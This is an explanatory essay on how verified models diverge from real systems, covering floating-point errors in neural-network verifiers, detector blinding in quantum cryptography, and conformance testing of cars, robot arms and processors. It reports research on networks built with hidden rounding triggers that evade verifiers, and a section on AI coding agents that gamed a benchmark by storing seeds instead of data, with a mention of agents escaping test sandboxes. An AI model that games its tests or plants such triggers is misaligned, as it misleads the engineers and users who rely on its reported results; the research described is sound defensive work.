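A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. A network that classifies images gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. The usual theorem about such a network is that it is robust around a particular image, meaning that it assigns the same class to every image within a distance ε of that one.

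Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in the 64-bit format. Above 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, this format can represent only every second whole number. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ can therefore round the result back to 2⁵³, so that

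(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Exact arithmetic gives 1 in both cases. In the 32-bit format, which many networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A network's designer rarely fixes the order of its additions. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On some machines, the order varies from run to run.

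A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can give, whatever precision and order of operations its computer uses. Many verifiers handle rounding carefully in their own calculations, but that makes them only theoretically sound.

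Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, a method many verifiers use, can bound the exact answer but miss the result a computer produces. The method replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After each addition it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact answer always lies between them. Let ω be 2⁵³, and suppose the verifier adds 1, 1 and ω in that order. The first sum is 2, and the floating-point format can represent ω + 2, so nothing needs rounding and the interval contains only the exact answer, ω + 2. A computer that starts with ω and adds 1 twice rounds back to ω each time, so its result is outside the interval.

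Interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, the verifier could look for the order that gives the smallest result, because a lower bound for that order holds for all the others. But there is no simple rule for finding it. Adding from the largest number to the smallest does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. If so, no known method solves it quickly in general.

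### Networks with a hidden trigger

Szász and colleagues built networks in which an error of 1 in nine quadrillion changes almost every answer. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate a sum such as ω + 1 − ω. The result depends only on the computer's precision or on the order of the additions. One result leaves the network's answers unchanged, and the other makes the network give wrong ones. When the sum gave the second result, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

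One design used a change of precision as its trigger, and three used a change in the order of additions, each harder for a verifier to detect than the last. Szász and colleagues ran the three order-based networks in eight environments that differed in software library, processor type and batch size. They then gave all four designs to eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations.

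| Trigger | Where it worked | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the precision it targeted | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

With one popular library on a graphics processor, the first of the order-based networks correctly classified 0.11% of the digits when given one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten. A tester who used only batches of ten would have missed the problem.

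The last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because the hardest trigger did not work in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The verifiers that missed it failed to meet the definition of practical soundness, but this did not endanger users of those environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover every order of operations a complicated computer might use, because hardly anyone can list them all. The result for precision is more worrying, since engineers often run a network at a different precision from the one the verifier used. Szász and colleagues say the verifiers that caught the second order-based trigger were lucky, because their methods did not guarantee it.

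These attacks require an opponent who can choose the weights. That is realistic when a company downloads a network from a stranger and uses a verifier to decide whether to trust it. An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), needed no control over the weights. They darkened an image until a verifier only just certified it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it until the real network misclassified it.

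### The same check with ordinary and hostile weights

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) directly compares meeting the excluded case by chance with searching for it. Murray tested a formally verified robustness checker that calculates with exact fractions. The checker computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is greater than Lε for every other class, no image within distance ε of the original can change the answer. Because L is usually larger than necessary, most certified images have some slack, and Murray wanted to know whether this slack would absorb the rounding errors of floating-point execution.

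The certificates held in practice for three networks with ordinary training, which classified handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. At the standard distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray's search refuted none of the test images' certificates. False certificates existed only at distances of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter.

Murray then acted as an opponent who controls the weights. The altered digit network adds a million to every value in its last hidden layer, and the next layer subtracts the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But in the 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million gives 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125. These rounding errors accumulate across the layer and were about a million times larger than in the original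 network.

The altered network classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, down from 98.40%, and the checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same method gave 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the photographs, or 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

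The checker used the same Lipschitz constants and nearly the same leads for the ordinary and altered networks, so its calculations could not distinguish them. It had no recorded failures on ordinary networks because their rounding errors were tiny. Networks trained in the usual way tend to have tiny rounding errors, but the checker never tested for this.

### Including the arithmetic in the proof

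One remedy is to model the deployment exactly. If engineers fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of additions, a verifier can follow the same steps, and interval arithmetic becomes practically sound. But the network must then use those same settings everywhere it runs. According to *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural-network calculations, software that makes results exactly repeatable reduces speed and takes engineering effort.

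Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order, as long as the total fits in the available memory, and the rounding error from multiplication has a known limit. Jia and Rinard had recommended something similar in 2020. Szász and colleagues did not propose a practically sound verifier of their own.

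Murray kept floating-point arithmetic but changed the check so that the winning class's lead must exceed Lε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the result for any image within ε. This more conservative check rejected all the false certificates from the experiments and certified nothing at the standard distances for the altered networks. For digits, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised it to 27.52%. The new check still relies on standard rounding rules, and it does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one or uses its own shortcuts.

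A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small problems of this type. On average, a verifier gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. One problem concerned SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.9374999 for an input of 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would be wrong about the real program, even though the error is less than a ten-millionth.

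### Blinded detectors in quantum cryptography

In quantum key distribution, two people agree on a secret key by exchanging single particles of light. Most cryptography depends on conjectures that certain mathematical problems are hard, but the security proofs for quantum key distribution rely instead on quantum mechanics and on a description of the equipment.

In the best-known scheme, Alice sends Bob a series of photons, each carrying one bit. She encodes each bit in one of two ways, called bases, chosen at random. Bob also picks a basis at random for each measurement. If he picks Alice's basis, he gets her bit, and otherwise his result is random. Afterwards they announce their bases publicly and keep only the rounds where the bases matched. An eavesdropper, Eve, does not know the basis when the photon passes. If she measures in the wrong one, she disturbs the photon, and Bob will get the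 wrong bit half the time, even if he uses Alice's basis. Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits, and the theorem uses the error rate to give an upper limit on how much Eve can know about the rest.

The proofs assumed that Bob's detectors respond to single photons. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* that an outsider could prevent this. They tested two commercial systems, from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. The detectors normally hold a high voltage, so one photon sets off a large current, which the system records as a click. A steady beam of about a thousandth of a watt lowers that voltage. The detectors then no longer respond to single photons and click only for light pulses above a certain brightness.

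Eve can use this to control what Bob records. She measures each of Alice's photons in a random basis and sends Bob a bright pulse carrying her result. If Bob has chosen the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector and makes it click. If he has chosen the other basis, the pulse splits equally between two detectors, and neither half is bright enough to make a detector click. In the ID Quantique system, a pulse of 932 microwatts always triggered whichever detector it reached, and a pulse of half that power never did. Bob therefore records only bits that Eve already has. He misses half of her pulses, but this isn't suspicious, because the fibre and detectors normally lose more than half of Alice's photons anyway. Eve then listens to the public discussion and does the same processing as Bob to obtain the final key.

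Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors and designed the rest of the attack from standard components, but they did not build a complete eavesdropper for either product. Others had already tested one on a 290-metre experimental link.

The security theorem was still true. It established that if the detectors behave as described, a low error rate means that Eve knows little about the key. In the attack, the detectors no longer behave as described, so the error rate is low even though Eve knows the whole key. The error rate was supposed to expose eavesdroppers, but it can do so only if the same assumption about the detectors holds. Even decades of normal operation might not have revealed the problem, because carefully timed bright pulses do not enter a fibre by accident.

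ID Quantique introduced countermeasures after the researchers warned it, and MagiQ said it had discontinued the model. Lydersen and colleagues thought a brightness meter at the entrance to Bob's equipment would be adequate against blinding, but they wanted its readings included in the security proof and warned that some control pulses might be too faint for it to detect. In their view, engineers should remove the large loopholes and account for the remaining imperfections in the proofs. They did not conclude that provable security is impossible in practice.

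### Proofs that do not trust the equipment

The security proof for device-independent quantum key distribution makes no assumption about how the devices work inside. Alice and Bob share pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. In each round, both choose a measurement setting at random and record one of two results. From many rounds they calculate a number S, which measures how strongly their results agree across the settings. If the devices had fixed their answers in advance, or if Eve had dictated them without knowing the settings, S could not exceed 2. Entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. A value above 2 therefore shows that nobody could have known all the results beforehand, and the proof converts the excess into a limit on Eve's knowledge.

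This is an over-approximation, since the theorem covers every device that could produce the observed results, including a blinded detector. But Alice and Bob must count every round. If they could discard rounds in which a detector failed to click, Eve could make the detectors respond only when the settings suited her and fake a high value of S. Because every round counts, the equipment has to detect particles very efficiently.

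*Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as free of assumptions about the devices' "internal workings", but the method still requires other assumptions. Alice and Bob need a public channel on which Eve can't forge messages. Their random settings must be independent of the devices and of Eve. The devices must not secretly transmit the settings or results, and the devices at the two ends must not exchange settings during a round. An opponent might attack any of these conditions, perhaps by hiding a radio transmitter in a device or tampering with a random-number generator. However, the list is much shorter than a full description of a detector, and it mostly concerns what enters and leaves each laboratory, which Alice and Bob can control with shielding and separate equipment.

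Device-independent quantum key distribution works but is extremely slow. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, entangled two atoms through 11 km of fibre and collected 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours (26 days). At an estimated 0.112 secret bits per pair, that gives about 135,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. The security analysis for this run accounts for the limited amount of data and allows a failure probability of one in 100,000. An earlier experiment with trapped ions had achieved this kind of security over only 3.5 metres of fibre.

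Lu and colleagues also got a positive result at 100 km, but only for the rate Alice and Bob would approach with unlimited rounds. The fibre was on spools, and all the equipment was in one laboratory. The two measurements were too close together to test the assumption that no signal passed between them. Other groups are trying to simplify the equipment. Ishihara and colleagues calculated that a scheme using ordinary optical components could work over longer distances than existing ones, and *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) describes a link with a trapped ion at one end and only a photon measurement at the other.

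### A data store that did not store its data

An assumption can also fail because a program optimises against it, with no opponent involved. The key-value store that kept a seed instead of its data came from an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a complete store for one particular workload, then test and revise it over up to 50 rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, the reported throughput of one run jumped sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that retrieves data.

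The program kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the benchmark's value from it. For 250 million values of 100 bytes each, a typical size in these experiments, this cuts the stored data from 25 GB to 4 GB. The shortcut never failed in testing. But there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values and only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, so almost any value that a real client saved would come back wrong.

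No one had asked the agents to cheat. Krentsel and colleagues, who apply the same analysis to AI agents that escaped supposedly sealed test environments in 2026, point out that such behaviour requires neither deception nor intent. An optimiser only has to keep whatever scores best. Suppose one candidate program in a thousand exploits a gap in the tests, and that any program that does so outscores every program that doesn't. The chance that the top-scoring program exploits the gap is 63% after 1,000 random candidates and over 99% after 5,000. Agents that learn from their test results can find such an exploit much sooner.

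Krentsel and colleagues argue that a machine-checked proof would not have closed the gaps here either. That is correct for a proof that covers only the benchmark's values, because the store does return those. But one of Liu and colleagues' specifications already requires each read to return the last value written. An attempt to prove this for all possible values would have failed and revealed the shortcut. The tests missed it because they checked the requirement only for values that the program could predict. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with randomness hidden from the agents, and checks that the data survives a restart.

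The agents also found other shortcuts. In a recording of real requests to Meta's servers, the keys were whole numbers with few gaps, so one version of the program used each key directly as a position in a table. This would mix up the data for most other kinds of keys. A second AI agent, which audited the code every 15 rounds, added a test with scrambled keys. The replacement without this shortcut was 17% slower. Another version returned a half-written value about once in 225 million reads, or about once every four minutes at a million reads per second. The tests caught this error only because they included so many reads.

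Some weaknesses survived. One store discards new data if the first 64 slots it checks are full, which a comment in its code describes as something that "should be extremely rare". That may be true for the benchmark, but someone who can choose the keys might be able to fill those slots on purpose. Liu and colleagues think that better tests may not be enough when an optimiser gains speed by skipping a rare case, and that some form of verification will probably be necessary.

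In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such weaknesses before deployment. They took 30 programs that AI agents had optimised for tasks such as scheduling, and looked for valid workloads on which each program did worse than the human-written original. They found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the new program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it crashed or gave an invalid result, and in six its solutions were worse.

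Changing the instructions to the AI agents did not prevent these problems. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the scores of programs with known weaknesses, the final programs avoided those weaknesses but had a smaller advantage over the originals. Some were close to the human-written version, which suggests that part of the reported improvement had come from fitting the benchmark. Because the workloads were chosen to expose weaknesses, the total of 49 does not indicate how often ordinary users would run into one.

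## Testing whether a model fits the real system

Engineers can run the real system and compare its recorded behaviour with the model to look for cases the model excludes before an opponent or an optimiser finds them. These measurements also supply the values assumed in the earlier error bounds, such as the lowest deceleration of the brakes. But a model can agree with the recorded behaviour in several senses, and the sense determines which theorems carry over to the real system.

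### Three definitions of conformance

The strictest definition is a simulation relation, the one-way version of the bisimulation described earlier, in which the model must be able to match every step of the real system. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that if this relation holds, temporal-logic requirements proved for the model's states also hold for the real system's. However, engineers can establish the relation only if they can observe the real system's states, and a car has many states that its sensors do not measure.

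Trace conformance compares only the outputs, which are the quantities engineers measure. A trace is the full record of the outputs over one run, and the model must be able to produce every trace that the real system can. If every modelled trace meets a requirement, every real trace does too, even if the requirement concerns order or timing, such as slowing down within a second of a warning. But real traces contain sensor noise and small disturbances, which a simple model can rarely reproduce exactly.

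Reachset conformance is weaker still. It requires only that, at each moment, every output of the real system lies in the set of outputs the model can reach at that moment. If Yₖ is the set of possible outputs at time step k, the condition is

Yₖ(real system) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

for every time step and every possible test, where a test consists of a starting state and a series of commands.

| Definition | What the model must match | What carries over |
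|---|---|---|
| Simulation relation | Every step from state to state | Temporal-logic requirements about states |
| Trace conformance | Every complete record of outputs | Requirements about the outputs over a whole run |
| Reachset conformance | Every output at its own moment | Safety requirements, which forbid certain outputs |

Suppose a model of a car has only two behaviours, driving at a constant 10 m/s and at a constant 20 m/s, while the real car switches between the two speeds. The car's speed is always one that the model can reach, so the model is reachset conformant. A proof that the modelled speed never exceeds 25 m/s therefore applies to the car, but a proof that the speed never changes does not apply, because no single run of the model matches the car's record.

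Safety requirements carry over from the model to the car only if the model is reachset conformant, meaning that it can reach every output the car can produce. Otherwise, the model could satisfy a requirement to avoid an output that the car can still produce. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses this definition because many practical questions, such as whether a robot can hit someone, are about avoiding certain outputs, and because it permits simpler models.

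### Fitting the smallest uncertainty that covers the data

Engineers can construct a reachset-conformant model from test data. They first record the starting state, commands and measured outputs of each test. Next they choose the model's equations and where uncertainty may enter, such as the starting state, the motion or the sensors. They then compute the set of outputs the model can reach in each test, and choose the smallest uncertainties for which every measurement lies inside the corresponding set.

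For example, a car brakes several times from 20 m/s, and a sensor records its speed after one second and after two. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², the model predicts 12 m/s and 4 m/s. The largest differences between the readings and these predictions are 0.3 m/s after one second and 0.5 m/s after two. The engineer lets the deceleration differ from 8 m/s² by up to α and each speed reading be wrong by up to β. The reachable readings then extend α + β either side of the prediction after one second and 2α + β after two, so the model covers all the data if

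α + β ≥ 0.3 and 2α + β ≥ 0.5.

The engineer minimises the sum of the two widths, 3α + 2β, and gets α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The deceleration is then at least 7.8 m/s². With a reaction time of half a second, the required gap from 20 m/s rises from 35 m to 35.6 m. Minimising is essential because α = 8 would also cover the data but would allow zero deceleration under braking.

The result depends on where the engineer allows uncertainty. A model with perfect brakes and a sensor error of up to 0.5 m/s covers the same data and requires only 35 m. Reachset conformance checks only whether the model covers the readings, so it cannot show whether the brakes or the sensor caused the differences. To find out, the engineer would need other evidence, such as a test of the sensor alone.

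Real systems have many outputs, so Lützow and Althoff describe the uncertainties as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and several vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, and contains every point

c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …

for which each λ lies between −1 and 1. In one dimension this is an interval, and in two it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Enlarging an uncertainty means stretching the vectors. When the model's equations are linear, finding the smallest stretches that cover the data is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For curved relationships, Lützow and Althoff linearise the model around the expected path and add a bound on the error when they compute the final reachable sets.

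The method that computes the reachable sets can also make a poor model appear to fit. If it over-approximates the sets, a measurement may lie inside the computed set but outside the model's exact reachable set. The later safety proof must therefore use the same method or one that over-approximates more.

### A research car on new data

Lützow and Althoff tried their method on EDGAR, an automated research car. They fitted a simple model of its steering and motion to 84 short tests and checked it against 304 others. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when they supplied the car's dimensions and steering ratio, and 93.6% when the method also estimated those values from the data.

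They regard this as good performance on real data, and it is good for a model of ordinary driving. But reachset conformance requires every measurement to lie inside the model's reachable set, so neither model conformed to the new tests. Multiplying the uncertainties by 1.2 raised the shares inside to 99.2% and 97.6%, and multiplying them by three brought every measurement inside. An engineer who picks the factor of three after seeing the new data has in effect used those data to fit the model, and needs fresh tests to check it.

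Lützow and Althoff suggest that the large factor reflects outliers and that removing them would also reduce the failures. Removing them is safe if the sensor was wrong, but if the car really did something unusual, the engineer would be deleting cases that a safety proof should cover.

In the fitted model, most of the uncertainty was in the sensors, with position readings allowed to be wrong by up to 2.8 m in one direction and 1.8 m in the other. A safety proof that allows for such errors will require large clearances. Lützow and Althoff say they make no mathematical claim about data the method was not given.

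### A robot arm that became unstable

A model can cover a large set of measurements and still give badly wrong predictions after an engineer changes the controller. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) recorded a six-joint robot arm for 33 minutes and 20 seconds as it moved between random positions, taking a measurement every four milliseconds. They treated every measurement as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 overlapping tests for each joint.

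They then fitted six models of increasing detail. The simplest modeled only the arm's motion. The most detailed also included the observer, a program that estimates the joints' speeds, and the short delays in sending commands and receiving measurements. All six covered all the data, but the simple models needed far more uncertainty to do so. For the first joint, the measure of the reachable sets' size fell from 0.0322 in the simplest model to 0.0022 in the most detailed, and the uncertainty in acceleration fell by about two-thirds.

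A computer then chose the controller that would keep the arm closest to its intended path. The engineers had originally set the controller's natural frequency, which determines how strongly it corrects errors, to 20. For the first joint, the computer chose 100 using the simplest model and 19.3 using the most detailed one. The correction for a position error grows with the square of the natural frequency, so the simplest model led to a correction about 27 times as strong.

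The real arm became unstable under the controllers based on the models that left out the delays. A strong correction that arrives late can push a joint past its target, and the next correction then pushes it back too far. The models without delays could not predict this, and the original data showed no sign of it because the arm had been running with a gentler controller.

Liu and colleagues give two explanations. Reachset conformance does not preserve stability, a system's tendency to settle after a disturbance. The tests had also failed to produce the relevant behaviour, and provoking it on purpose could have damaged the arm or endangered its operator. Their remedy is to fit the model, choose a controller, run the arm with it, add the new measurements to the data, and repeat until the existing model fits the new measurements. The most detailed model passed on the first attempt. The procedure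 is sensible, but its first round can put an unstable controller on a real machine, so engineers need some other protection while they use it.

### Speeds between and beyond the tests

In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) tested how far a fitted model extends to new conditions. A robot pressed its tip against a wooden board and withdrew. The model had one mode for free movement and another for contact, and it included uncertainty in each mode and in the switch between them.

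Tang and Althoff fitted the model to ten tests, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. It covered every measurement from 15 further tests at three speeds in between. The model failed at 0.25 m/s, which was above the robot's normal range. The harder impact tilted the robot's mounting, and nothing in the slower tests had indicated how much. After they added a single test at 0.25 m/s to the data, the new model covered the other tests at that speed and those at 0.225 m/s.

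Widening the model's coverage also raised the error it allowed in a force measurement during contact from about 154 N to 240 N, which is a lot if the aim is to prove that the force never exceeds 300 N. Tang and Althoff also extended the original model to a second, larger robot by adding one test of that robot. The extended model covered nearly everything the second robot did, but at 0.1 m/s the robot's position left the reachable set by less than 0.2 mm for a twentieth of a second.

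These results support testing at the extremes of the intended range and relying on the model in between, but they don't show that this always works. For example, a machine that vibrates strongly at one speed could behave well at both ends of its range and badly in the middle.

### Searching for a disagreement

Falsification is more aggressive than the robot tests, which followed ordinary or random movements. A computer searches for a starting state and inputs that make the model's outputs differ from the real system's. Abbas and colleagues give both the same inputs and measure how far their outputs are from violating the two tolerances described earlier, τ for time and ε for value. An optimiser then changes the inputs to reduce this margin. If the margin becomes negative, the engineer has found a case in which the outputs differ by more than the tolerances allow. The engineer doesn't need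 to know how the real system works inside, which is useful when a component comes from another company.

Abbas and colleagues argue that comparing the real system with a trusted model has an advantage over testing it directly against its specification, which is often incomplete. A system that stays close to the model, they say, will share the model's good behaviour even where no formal requirement covers it. This advantage depends on people having examined the model's behaviour closely enough to trust it.

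In one experiment, the researchers altered a simulated navigation system in 15 ways. They required that each altered version never be in a different mode from the original for more than half a second at a time. They ran the search for violations 20 times per alteration, with up to 500 tests in each run, and it caught 12 of the 15. A single test was enough to find a violation when they had moved one group of switching thresholds. No run found a violation when they had moved another group, and they concluded that those changes did not matter for this requirement.

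Other results show why such a conclusion calls for caution. For one of the alterations that the search did catch, seven of the 20 runs used all 500 tests without finding a disagreement. An engineer who had made only one of those seven runs would have thought that the systems agreed. Finding a disagreement is enough to show that the systems differ, but a search that finds none is only evidence that they agree, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search detects disagreements that exist.

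### Agreement with a stated probability

Many systems behave slightly differently each time, even with identical inputs, so no useful bound may cover every run. Qin and colleagues therefore define conformance with a probability. If d is the distance between the outputs of two systems that receive the same input, the systems are (ε, δ)-conformant when

Pr(d ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Comparing the two systems' probability distributions can be misleading. Suppose each of two cars is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 m along a road, independently of the other. Their distributions are identical, yet the cars may be 90 m apart in a given run.

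The definition lets a guarantee carry over from the model to the real system with a known loss in margin and probability. Suppose the model has a margin of at least c with probability at least 0.99, and the real system stays within ε of the model with probability at least 0.95. The chance that either condition fails is at most 0.01 + 0.05, so both hold with probability at least 0.94. When both hold, the real margin is at least c − ε, because by the earlier rule a distance of ε changes the margin by at most ε.

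Engineers can estimate ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution. They run both systems k times, measure the distance each time and sort the distances from smallest to largest. The bound is the distance in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest distance. If the next run is like the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in at least 95 of them it does not exceed the bound. With fewer than 19 runs, the position is beyond the end of the list, so the method gives no finite bound for δ = 0.05. The 95% is an average over repeated sets of runs, so an engineer may by bad luck collect 99 runs with unusually small distances and get a bound that is too small.

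Qin and colleagues tried this with two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. From 700 runs of a sharp left turn, they calculated that the two cars would stay within 1.88 m of each other with probability 0.95, and 96% of 300 further runs did. The estimate was accurate, but it is of little use for checking the experiment's requirement that a car stay within 2.25 m of the centre of the lane. If the first car stays within 0.37 m of the centre, the estimate implies that the second will probably meet the requirement, but about 63% of the possible starting positions were already further away than that.

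Both controllers ran in a simulator. The same calculation would work if one of the two systems were a real car, but each run would then require driving the car, and the engineer would have to reproduce each drive's starting conditions in the model.

### Gaps that vary from place to place

A single ε has to cover the largest disagreement between the model and the real system. A model may be excellent on a straight road and poor in a tight bend, and the proof then has to assume the bend's larger error on the straight road too. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces ε with a function γ(x, u), which bounds the disagreement after one time step for each state x and command u. A designer can add a disturbance bounded by γ to the model and construct a controller that works for every disturbance within that bound.

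They compare the model with the other system at closely spaced states and commands, then train a neural network to output a value at least as large as the difference at each of those points. To cover the points in between, they add a constant that depends on the spacing and on how fast the difference and the network's output can change. In principle, this covers infinitely many cases with finitely many measurements, like the simulations at whole-number speeds described earlier.

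One example was a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. At the measured points, the network's error bound was at most 0.11 m per step along one axis and 0.08 m along the other. The reported figures imply that the constant for the points in between adds about 0.2 m. The robot moves at most 0.3 m along each axis in a step, so the guaranteed error bound can be as large as the movement. A finer grid would reduce the constant but take longer, and data collection and training for the existing grid already took about a day and a half.

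The guarantee also assumes that the difference between the two systems changes gradually. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the rate of change from a finite number of measurements, so a sudden jump between two measured points, such as when a wheel loses its grip, could invalidate the bound.

Sangeerth and Jagtap used a simulator as the "real" system in both of their examples. They ran the robot in Gazebo and a pendulum in PyBullet, which model physics in more detail than the equations under test. They chose these simulators because both resemble reality closely and make data easy to produce. Extending the result to a physical robot would require measuring how far that robot departs from the simulator and adding the difference.

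### Litmus tests for processors

Software engineers face a similar problem with processors. Most modern processors have several cores that share one memory. Proofs about programs that run on several cores depend on a memory model, which specifies what values a core may read while others are writing.

On ordinary Intel and AMD processors, each core keeps its writes in a small buffer for a while and can carry out a later read before those writes reach shared memory. The natural model, in which the cores' operations take effect one at a time and each core's follow the order in its program, therefore doesn't fit these processors. Suppose the memory locations x and y both contain 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. Under the model, at least one core must read 1, because the last read comes after both writes. On the real processors, both cores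 can read 0, because each can read while the other's write is still in its buffer.

A real program might use x and y as flags that mean "I am using the printer". Each core sets its own flag, then checks the other's and prints only if it reads 0. One can correctly prove that the cores never print at the same time in the natural model, but on the real chip both can read 0 and start printing.

A litmus test is a short program of this kind, together with a question about which final values are possible. Engineers run it on a chip millions of times, vary the timing and count the outcomes. They then check that the model allows every outcome they saw. Reachset conformance requires the same thing, but for measurements over time instead of final values.

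If a test produces an outcome the model forbids, either the model or the chip is wrong. Sometimes the chip has been wrong. On ARM's Cortex-A9, a core that read the same location twice could get a newer value first and an older one second, and ARM acknowledged the hardware fault. If an outcome the model allows never appears, the model may permit more than any chip does, or the outcome may require rare timing. Manufacturers may also want to keep the outcome allowed so that they can make future chips faster, in which case a program verified only against the observed outcomes could fail on the next generation.

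### What 2,995 successful tests show

Suppose an engineer has fixed a model and its bounds, and then runs n new tests in which every measurement stays inside. If a fraction p of all such tests would violate the bounds, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

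n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests.

| Violation rate to rule out | Tests needed without a violation, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If one violation occurs, the number of tests needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at least 95% of such test campaigns would reveal a violation. It does not mean that this car has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand.

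A rate of 1 in 1,000 is also high for many purposes. A driver who brakes 20 times a day would exceed the bound about once every 50 days. Most of those cases might be harmless, because a car usually has more room than it needs, but the tests alone do not show that.

The tests must also be independent, and large data sets often contain far fewer independent tests than they seem to. The robot arm's 497,880 tests came from 33 minutes of movement, and two tests that start four milliseconds apart record almost the same movement. If separate two-second stretches were independent, the recording would contain 1,000 tests. If none of those showed a violation, they would rule out only violation rates above about 3 in 1,000, and only if the engineers had not also used them to fit the model. Similarly, 2,995 stops by one car on one afternoon show little about other tyres or weather.

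Falsification tests do not count towards the total either. The calculation applies when situations occur as often in testing as they do in use, whereas a falsification search deliberately favours difficult ones. Engineers have good reason to do both, because random tests put an upper bound on the rate of ordinary failures and the search may find a rare failure that thousands of random tests would miss.

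### The assumption that deployment resembles the tests

The figure of 2,995 is valid only if the system will meet the same mixture of conditions in use as it did in the tests. Suppose a fraction q of all stops take place in conditions that the tests left out, such as ice. In the worst case every one of these violates the bounds, so the overall rate is at most

(1 − q)p + q.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this comes to about 0.011, or 11 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% of conditions that the tests didn't cover. More tests on dry roads would reduce only p, and even if p were zero, the bound would still be 10 in 1,000.

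The engineer can estimate q, perhaps by counting icy days in weather records. This estimate is reliable only if next winter resembles past ones and the car is sold where the records come from. Evidence for either condition will depend on further assumptions. Testing can't end this regress, because past observations support a prediction only if the future resembles the past in some relevant way. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and it applies to predictions about eclipses as much as to predictions about brakes.

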